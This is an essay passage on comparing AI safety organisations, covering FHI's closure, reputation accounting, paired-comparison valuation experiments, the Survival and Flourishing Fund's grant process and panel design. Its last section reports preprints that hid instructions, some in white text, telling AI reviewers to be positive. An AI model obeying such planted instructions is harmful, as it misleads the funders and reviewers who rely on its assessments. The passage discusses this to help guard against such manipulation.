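Poor early advocacy may make people less willing to listen to better arguments later. *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* considered whether the parliamentary group that grew out of CSER's research might "poison the well" in this way. Sempere thought this unlikely, and worried more that the group might have discouraged someone else from starting a better one. Advocacy may also do harm by succeeding too soon. When Open Philanthropy helped to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it feared that the think tank might draw attention to AI and lead to premature, harmful regulation.

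These harms leave little evidence. An official who found a briefing foolish is unlikely to write a letter saying so, and a university would have no reason to include such a letter in a case study. A reviewer could interview officials who attended early briefings and similar officials who did not, and ask both groups what they think of the subject now. To find out whether an organisation displaced a better one, the reviewer could ask funders which proposals they turned down because another organisation already seemed to be doing the work.

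Companies may also use ethics research to deflect concern about larger risks, as supporters of a narrow definition of AI safety fear. To show this, the reviewer would need a case in which a company cited the ethics work while resisting a safety measure, and a reason to think it would otherwise have accepted the measure. Evidence that the company funded the research is not enough. Companies can also use alignment research this way, by citing their work on future catastrophes to avoid questions about harm from their current products.

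A company with ten equally good excuses would behave the same way if it lost one of them, so the counterfactual harm of each is zero. The Shapley rule assigns each a tenth of the harm. Sempere (2019) makes the same calculation for ten people who each release a copy of a dangerous model when one release would have done all the damage. If the excuses are ethics projects, a donor would achieve nothing by withdrawing money from one of them, though a historian could still hold all ten partly responsible.

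### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

A university's rules can prevent a centre from doing work it has the money and people to do. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. From 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, stopped it from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

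Sandberg reports that a large part of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent because of the hiring freezes and the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments. FHI staff once counted 308 emails between the approval of a small grant and the arrival of the money. GovAI, by then FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough describes a COVID-19 forecasting project that was offered money to expand worldwide. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

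Most of this evidence comes from people who worked at FHI, and some of them also blame the institute. Sandberg concedes that it invested too little in its relationship with the faculty and did not adapt its management as it grew. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, wrote when he resigned in 2021 that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI before moving to Cambridge, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". As Ough notes, the Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large and unusual questions, was still operating in the same faculty in November 2024. The rules alone therefore probably don't explain the closure.

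Another possible cause of the closure was a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996. He published it with an apology in January 2023, and Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August, the university concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, Oxford told him that the email played no part in the closure and that the university lacked the capacity to manage the institute. Oxford's public statement gave no specific reason.

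The loss from the restrictions is smaller than the value of everything FHI might have done, because money and people can move elsewhere. If a funder gives £6 million of an unspent grant to a group half as effective, the loss is equivalent to £3 million of the original centre's work. GovAI alone had grown to about FHI's peak size by the end of 2025, and Ord continued his work on AI governance elsewhere in Oxford. The forecasting project is a clearer loss, because worldwide forecasts of a second wave were useful only before it arrived.

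Ord said in a eulogy for FHI that its death had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed. If the faculty's restrictions and FHI's own management would each have been enough to close it, then neither has any counterfactual responsibility, since FHI would have closed without it. The Shapley rule assigns half the responsibility to each, which makes more sense in a history.

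A simpler question for a donor considering a university centre is whether the university will let the centre spend the money. The donor can ask how long the last grant took to become available and how many funded posts are empty. CSER, CFI and CHAI, unlike MIRI, depend on a host university, though FHI's experience does not show that Cambridge or Berkeley obstruct their centres.

### Three ways to treat reputation

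A centre's reputation is what other people believe about its competence and judgement. It affects whether officials return a call, whether good candidates apply for jobs and whether funders read a proposal. Reviewers can leave these effects out, include them as a wide range or report them separately.

Suppose an alignment group and a broad-mandate centre cost the same. The reviewer can document 50 units of risk reduction from the group and 30 from the centre, and guesses that the centre's reputation is worth another −10 to +70 units.

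- If the reviewer leaves reputation out, the group leads by 50 to 30. This treats the centre's reputation as worth exactly zero, which hardly anyone believes.
- If the reviewer adds the range, the centre's total runs from 20 to 100. Readers will tend to remember the midpoint of 60, which puts the centre ahead because of a guess.
- If the reviewer reports reputation separately, the documented totals stay at 50 and 30. A note beside them gives the evidence about each organisation's reputation, good and bad, and explains that the centre's would have to be worth at least 20 units more than the group's to close the gap.

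Reporting reputation separately is the least misleading option, because it shows readers how much of the comparison depends on their opinion of it. Readers can still ignore the note or use it to justify a choice they have already made. Stating the 20 units helps, because anyone who prefers the centre then has to argue that its reputation is worth that much.

Separate reporting also makes it easier to avoid double counting. If a centre's reputation attracts a grant, and the reviewer has already credited the centre with attracting that funder, the reviewer shouldn't count the grant again as a benefit of reputation. The note should cover only effects that appear nowhere else, such as an official's greater readiness to take advice.

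Some of a university centre's reputation comes from its university. According to Ough, FHI's staff were reluctant to leave Oxford because they valued the association. GovAI left Oxford in 2021, and four years later its policy director was helping to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice. GovAI evidently no longer needed to be part of Oxford, although it had built its early standing there. Tracking other teams that leave a university would show how much of a centre's influence comes from the university's name.

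Reputations can also fall for reasons that have little to do with research. The cryptocurrency businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed in late 2022. Ough writes that the fraud damaged the reputations of his allies, including FHI. A reviewer who had given FHI's reputation a fixed value in 2021 would soon have had to change it, even though FHI's published papers had not changed.

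Publishing a comparison can affect reputations. Open Philanthropy released only the ten highest scores on each measure of influence in its 2020 survey, because it was concerned that low scores would give readers a worse impression of an organisation than the evidence supported. It offered to discuss sharing more of the data with people who needed it for their work.

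## How experts and funders value unlike work

A reviewer who has counted an organisation's papers, worked out their cost and traced their effects may still have to judge whether a theorem is worth more than a clause in a European code of practice, because the two have no common unit. Researchers have tried to turn such judgements into numbers, and funders make them every year when they divide up their money.

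### Valuation by paired comparison

People find it hard to put a value on a single paper, but somewhat easier to say how many times more valuable it is than another. *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* traces this idea to the psychologist Thurstone, who wrote about paired comparison in 1927.

In the version for research, a judge sees two items at a time and gives a ratio, such as 10 or 0.01. One item serves as the reference and has a value of 1. The other values come from multiplying ratios along a chain. For example, if B is worth 3 times X, X is worth 2 times Y, and Y is worth 10 times the reference, then B is worth 3 × 2 × 10 = 60. A second chain of answers might put B at 20, and a direct comparison with the reference at 25. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, combines them:

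(60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 31

An ordinary average can give contradictory results with ratios. If one judge thinks a policy report is worth 10 times as much as a proof, and another thinks it is worth a tenth as much, the report averages 5.05 times the value of the proof. But if the judges' ratios are inverted before averaging, the proof averages 5.05 times the value of the report. The geometric mean is 1 both ways. However, it does not work when a judge thinks a piece of work did harm, because it cannot sensibly combine positive and negative numbers.

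In March 2022, Sempere tried the method in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*. Six effective altruism researchers each spent an hour or two comparing 15 documents, which ranged from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The reference was a paper by David Manheim and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant on how targets go wrong when people pursue them.

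The judges ranked the documents in roughly the same order but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable one was than another. Fin Moorhouse valued the best document at about 130,000 times the worst, a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude (powers of ten). For Gavin Leech, the ratio was about 4 trillion, or 12.6 orders of magnitude. These ratios matter to a donor at least as much as the order, because they determine how much extra it is worth paying for the better project.

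Individual judges also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's step-by-step comparisons implied that one document was worth 400 times another (2 × 100 × 2), but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. Leech tried hard to be consistent, but his answers still put the relative value of two documents at 10 by one chain of comparisons and 50,000 by another.

Some of this disagreement may have arisen because Sempere had not said whether "value" meant counterfactual value, Shapley value or something else, which confused a few judges. One judge, Linch Zhang, rated one of his own posts much higher than the other judges did, although he was harsher than most on another piece he had written.

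### A statistical improvement

Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalysed the same answers with a regression. The model assumes that each item has a true value for the judge and that each stated ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by some random error. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(stated ratio of i to j) = bᵢ − bⱼ + error

Here bᵢ is the logarithm of item i's value. The regression finds the values that best fit all of a judge's answers together, so nobody has to pick out chains by hand. It also gives each judge an inconsistency score, which is the typical size of the error. Five of the six judges scored between 0.86 and 1.04, so their answers typically missed the fitted ratio by a factor of between 2.4 and 2.8. Leech scored 2.22, a factor of about 9, but the score fell to 0.87 when Moss removed four outlying answers.

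Agreement among the six judges was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which impressed Moss. The figure is less impressive given that the documents ranged from a forum comment to information theory. Judges will agree less easily on a list of sound papers from CSER and CHAI, which would be much closer in value.

Pooling the judges' answers narrowed the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the value of Shannon's paper ran from 135 to 150,000 times the reference using Leech's answers alone, and from 44 to 10,740 times using all the judges' answers. Moss suspected that the model got the uncertainty wrong, and noted that judges may have made different assumptions about how soon someone else would have invented information theory.

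Moss and Sempere give future judges opposite advice. Sempere proposed letting judges revise their answers to make them more consistent. Moss would rather they didn't try to be consistent, because a judge who works out each answer from earlier ones adds no new information. Moss's advice seems better for measuring how much a judge knows, but someone about to spend money based on the answers might still want the contradictions resolved first.

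### Nine grants from 2018

In September 2022 Sempere reported a second test, on work much closer to the projects that AI safety donors have to compare. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had made nine sizeable grants to reduce AI risk. The grants paid for technical research at Stanford and Berkeley, research on the global politics of AI at Oxford, policy seminars at the Wilson Center in Washington, and several kinds of training, including a retraining programme at MIRI. Six researchers estimated how much difference each grant had made by 2022. They were to judge the grant rather than the project, so excellent research could score low if someone else would have paid for it.

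The judges used two methods. In the first, they again made paired comparisons, this time giving ranges that had a 90% chance of containing the answer. In the second, they arranged the comparisons in a tree, comparing each grant with a reference grant of the same kind and then the reference grants with a year's work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

Five judges used both methods on all nine grants, which gave 45 pairs of ranges. In 19 pairs (42%), the same judge's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. One judge had six such pairs and another had one. When two ranges do not overlap, at least one must be wrong, so if the ranges had contained the answer 90% of the time, at most about 20% of the pairs should have failed to overlap. The judges were therefore much too confident, and Sempere also thought the ranges were too narrow.

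After seeing their two sets of results, the judges gave a single best guess for each grant. One judge assigned 71% of the value of all nine grants to the Oxford grant, which supported the team that became GovAI. A scholarship for two students came second with 21.2%, and the other seven grants shared less than 8%. The Oxford grant was $429,770, roughly a tenth of the total, so by this judge's estimate it achieved about seven times as much per dollar as the nine grants did on average. At the time, GovAI was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre with a very broad mandate. A donor who accepted this estimate would think much better of broad-mandate centres, but it is one judge's opinion of one team.

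About a month after the first estimates, the judges discussed the grants for an hour and then divided roughly 100 points among them. The new estimates mostly agreed. For the Oxford grant, all six final ranges included the values from 48 to 54. This overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because one range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and would have overlapped with almost any other. Another judge gave a range of −16 to 54, and so thought the grant might have done harm.

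The judges may have converged because they learned from each other. If one knew that a fellow from the 2018 class had since done important work, for example, the others would have been right to raise their estimates. They may also have deferred to the most confident speaker or disliked disagreeing with the group. Sempere took the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy and suggested checking the result against a separate group that had not heard the discussion.

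The test can't separate learning from pressure, partly because other things changed besides the discussion. The judges answered a different kind of question afterwards, and Sempere compared means from before with medians from after. One of the six had only read the notes of the discussion. The judges were also Sempere's friends and colleagues, and had all received a briefing that some of them considered subjective, so they may have shared mistakes from the start. A better design would have each judge write down a reason for every change, which would help distinguish a judge who learned a fact, such as that the seminar series had ended, from one who moved because everyone else was higher.

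### Larks's annual reviews

Larks is the pseudonym of the private donor whose figures provide the best comparison of spending in 2020 and 2021. From 2016 to 2021, Larks read what each AI safety organisation had produced in the past year, wrote a short verdict on the more interesting pieces, and judged the organisation's total output against its budget. Larks then compared budgets with reserves to see how urgently each organisation needed money. Larks compared the job to that of a securities analyst, who advises investors on which companies to buy.

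Larks compared policy papers with theorems subjectively, without a formula, but did at least give reasons for the verdicts. For instance, Larks called a GovAI study of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear weapons, very detailed, but doubted how much anyone could learn about AI from a plan that failed. A reader who thinks failed treaties are instructive can agree that the study is detailed and still reject Larks's doubt about its relevance.

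Larks covered CSER's work on subjects other than AI only briefly, which suited donors interested in AI but left most of the centre's work barely assessed. By 2021, Larks also acknowledged undisclosed conflicts of interest and told readers to assume they could involve any of the organisations. Few people both know the field well enough to review it and have no ties to anyone in it.

The reviews stopped after that year. In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, Larks wrote that they had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people they helped. Some donors had said, occasionally years later, that they benefited from the reviews. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had mentioned them, but Larks knew of nothing he had done differently as a result.

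### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Larks advised other donors in general terms, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) turns judgements directly into grant amounts. It organises grants on behalf of a few wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes its method, the S-Process (short for "simulation process").

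A panel of recommenders helps decide where Tallinn's money goes. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how valuable the first dollar would be and how the value of further dollars falls. The recommenders then discuss the applications and adjust their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves, to show how much he wants to defer to each. Software uses the curves to work out a provisional allocation, putting each further dollar where it would be most valuable, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

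A small example shows how the curves work. A recommender has $300,000 to divide between a policy centre and an alignment group. The first dollar to the centre is worth 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $500,000. For the group, the value starts at 7 points and falls steadily to zero at $700,000. The centre gets the first $150,000, by which time its next dollar is also worth 7 points. The two then share the rest, leaving the centre with $200,000 and the group with $100,000. At those amounts, another dollar to either is worth 6 points, so moving money between them would gain nothing.

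This method concerns the yield of additional money, whereas Larks's comparison of output with budgets showed only the average yield. A recommender can admire an organisation and still give it nothing because it already has enough money, so the size of a grant is a poor measure of how highly recommenders rate its work.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*, the process generally favours applications that at least one recommender is excited about, rather than seeking consensus. In 2025 the fund added a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves, and that year's results clearly show the difference between the two approaches.

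| Source of the 2025 recommendation | MIRI | GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six recommenders) | $46,000 | $0 |
| Freedom Track (three recommenders) | $1,561,000 | $7,000 |
| Fairness Track (three recommenders) | $0 | $318,000 |
| Simulated average recommender | $0 | $431,000 |
| Total | $1,607,000 | $756,000 |

MIRI received more than twice as much money as GovAI, and 97% of MIRI's money came from one small group. If the average recommender had controlled all the money, GovAI would have received more than MIRI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, who argue that AI safety should cover more than existential risk, sat on the Fairness Track, which gave MIRI nothing.

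Recommenders often have ties to applicants. The Main Track's recommenders in 2025 included MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, its president, Nate Soares, and CFI's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is on GovAI's board. The results don't suggest that they favoured their own organisations, since the Main Track gave MIRI little and GovAI nothing. An applicant may receive nothing because recommenders with a conflict stood aside, because recommenders expected someone else to fund it, or because they thought poorly of the application.

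The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants up to 2026 shows how unevenly it has supported the four organisations.

| Organisation | Latest grant in its name | The one before |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,607,000 in 2025, as a matching pledge | $54,000 in 2024 |
| CHAI | $631,000 in early 2023, through BERI | $168,000 in late 2022, through BERI |
| CSER | $182,000 in early 2021, including $37,000 through BERI | $20,000 in early 2020, through BERI |
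| CFI | None | None |

Cambridge also received $280,000 in 2024 for AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme that Ó hÉigeartaigh directs. In 2026 none of the four organisations appeared under its own name, although MIRI received money on behalf of two projects it hosts. The list doesn't include rejected applications, so it is impossible to tell whether the others were turned down or never applied.

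The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) recommendation for MIRI rose thirtyfold from 2024 to 2025. Different judges are one possible reason, although *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz as Freedom Track recommenders, and both returned in 2025. By then, MIRI's work had changed and it was asking the public for money. The SFF had also begun to offer matching pledges, and its software gave a higher evaluation to applicants who accepted them. The two sums are therefore a poor measure of the panel's opinion of MIRI's research in those years.

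The total funding available also changes from year to year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main round of 2026 and ended up with $63.64 million, after Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder behind Open Philanthropy, joined Tallinn. A project that narrowly missed a grant in 2025 might have got one in 2026 without improving.

Other funders use simpler methods. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, score each proposal. *May 2021* (2021), the fund's round-up of its grants, reports that four of the six managers gave one proposal the highest possible score. The fund also gave up to $200,000 to David Krueger's new safety laboratory in Cambridge, partly because it would attract young researchers to the field, and $6,917 for an assistant to Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin at CSER. A single score is quick to give,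 but it doesn't show how fast the value of further money falls.

### The missing evaluator

GiveWell gives donors detailed estimates of what global health charities achieve, but nobody appears to have built a lasting equivalent for AI safety. Staff time does not seem to be the main obstacle. Sempere's second test took 20 to 40 hours for nine grants, and Sempere estimates that the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time staff could value every grant in effective altruism each year, perhaps 300 to 1,000 of them. But these would be quick valuations, of the kind that contradicted each other 42% of the time.

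Participants in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* offered several better explanations for the lack of an evaluator. A few large funders supply most of the money and have their own staff, so an evaluator would have few customers. One participant guessed that at least the top fifth of organisations would get funded anyway. The people best able to judge the work mostly prefer to do it or to make grants. The field is small and friendly, which discourages frank criticism, and it moves so fast that reviews soon go out of date.

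The hardest problem is the lack of feedback. GiveWell can check whether children sleep under bed nets, but no one can check whether a paper prevented a catastrophe. One participant replied that projects have measurable earlier steps, such as how well a laboratory detects known viruses in sewage before it is asked to find a new pandemic. Such measures help to compare two laboratories that do the same thing, but they don't help much to compare either laboratory with a group that drafts treaties.

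Another participant tried rough estimates for two unlike projects. A campaign for a law on training advanced AI had a 4% chance of success and would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point if it succeeded:

0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 in a million

For a year of research by a typical graduate of the MATS fellowship, the participant assumed that alignment was half of what humanity needed, that the field had solved 1% of it, and that this had taken 3,000 years of people's work:

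0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 1.7 in a million

So the campaign looked about 240 times as valuable as the researcher. But the participant, who called both estimates terrible, noted that a badly written law might make matters worse by 5 percentage points. The campaign's value would then be −2,000 in a million, far below the researcher's. The exercise is useful because it shows that the comparison depends almost entirely on whether the law would be a good one. A critic objected that poorly informed donors would remember only the final number, and preferred that organisations publish their own estimates for others to examine.

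The Survival and Flourishing Fund now provides part of what an evaluator would. To help other donors, its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what the recommenders would have funded with more money than Tallinn gave. Because the list gives amounts without reasons, those donors still have to trust the panel.

### How weights change a ranking

Any evaluator that covered all four organisations would have to decide how much weight to give technical, policy and training results. In the invented table below, a panel has scored an alignment group and a broad-mandate centre out of 10 for each type of result. The lower rows show the weighted averages.

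| | Alignment group | Broad-mandate centre |
|---|---|---|
| Technical results | 8 | 3 |
| Policy results | 2 | 7 |
| Training results | 4 | 6 |
| Average with weights of 60% technical, 20% policy, 20% training | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Average with equal weights | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Average with weights of 20% technical, 60% policy, 20% training | 3.6 | 6.0 |

The panel's opinion of the work is the same in every row. If training stays at 20%, the alignment group leads only when technical results count for more than 44%. Publishing that turning point is more honest than publishing one ranking, because readers can decide whether their own weighting falls above or below it. Someone who expects companies to adopt good safety methods voluntarily might give technical work 60%, while someone who expects them to need a law might give it 20%.

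Judges can also give one kind of work more weight without meaning to. If they use the whole scale for technical work but give nearly every policy project a 5 or a 6, the technical scores will determine the ranking even under equal weights. In the SFF's 2025 round, the Freedom and Fairness Tracks each had three recommenders and a planned budget of $2 million to $4 million. The final recommendations came to $13.99 million in the Freedom Track and $1.8 million in the Fairness Track. Tallinn was entitled to defer more to some people than to others because it was his money, but an evaluator that claimed to speak for donors in general would have to justify such a gap.

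### A fairer panel

First, the panel needs people from different disciplines. A computer scientist may miss a legal error in a paper on competition law, and a lawyer can't check a proof by Laidlaw and Russell. For each project, the panel needs at least two people who could have done the work themselves, plus others who understand how companies and governments might use it.

Panels should also score quality and relevance separately, as Larks in effect did with the study of the Baruch Plan. Specialists are best placed to judge whether a piece of work is correct and original, and the whole panel can then judge how much it would matter for AI risk if it were. Panels should multiply the two scores rather than average them. A brilliant paper with no bearing on AI risk might score 9 for quality and 1 for relevance, while a decent and fairly relevant paper might score 5 for each. Both average 5,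 but multiplying gives the first paper 9 and the second 25, which is closer to what a donor wants.

Hiding the authors' names and affiliations removes some of the effect of reputation. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin tested this at a computer science conference in 2017 and found that reviewers who could see the authors were more likely to recommend papers by famous people and from leading universities. Hiding names could remove an advantage for the Cambridge centres, and could remove either an advantage or a handicap for MIRI, depending on the judge. It will not always work, because anyone in the field would recognise MIRI's book or CHAI's assistance games, and evidence that a minister used a report usually includes the name of the organisation that wrote it. The panel could therefore score quality with the names hidden and look at the evidence of influence afterwards.

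The two elicitation tests suggest some further rules. Judges should agree beforehand on what "value" means and give their first scores alone. They should see some pairs twice, in a different order, so that the organiser can measure their inconsistency. They shouldn't score their own work or their employer's. The organiser should publish the scores from before and after discussion, and ask a second panel to repeat part of the exercise. Choosing projects at random from each organisation's full list would be fairer than letting each organisation submit its best five.

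All this takes time, which is why Larks gave up and why most funders rely on a few trusted people. A full panel would be far too much for a $50,000 decision, but well worth the time for a decision about the next ten years of a research centre.

### AI models as judges

Language models could make many more comparisons than a human panel, at little cost, and some research from 2025 and 2026 bears on whether to trust them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) presented pairs of research ideas, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which had worked better in experiments. On ideas about language processing, a system built around a specially trained version of GPT-4.1 chose correctly 64.4% of the time, while human experts did no better than chance, at 48.9%. Leading models without the special training also did no better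 than chance, but models have improved so much since then that this finding is probably out of date.

The experts' score is a reason to be cautious about relying on a panel. But each of these pairs had a known winner, and the model could learn from thousands of earlier examples. No comparable set of policy reports with known effects exists, so nobody can train or test a model in the same way on most of what CSER produces.

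Judgements about what a paper contains are easier to check, but a model's answers can influence the people checking them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh moved their scores closer to their language model's after reading its explanations. They may have noticed things they had missed, or they may have deferred to a fluent explanation. A panel that uses a model should therefore record its own scores before it sees the model's.

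Authors can also try to manipulate a model. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints that contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive, some in white text that a human reader would not see. An organisation that knew a model would help decide its funding would be similarly tempted, or could learn which phrases get higher ratings from the model. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence cautiously added AI-written reviews to the selection of papers for its 2026 conference. These supplemented the human reviews and gave no scores.

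A reviewer who wanted to use a model to assess the four organisations could run some quick checks first. If the model's ranking changes when the two items swap places, or when "University of Cambridge" replaces "MIRI" at the top of an otherwise identical summary, its scores are not fit for use. Passing those checks would show only that the model is consistent. To test accuracy, the reviewer would need pairs of projects whose results became known after the model's training ended, since a model trained on the results could repeat them without assessing the proposals.
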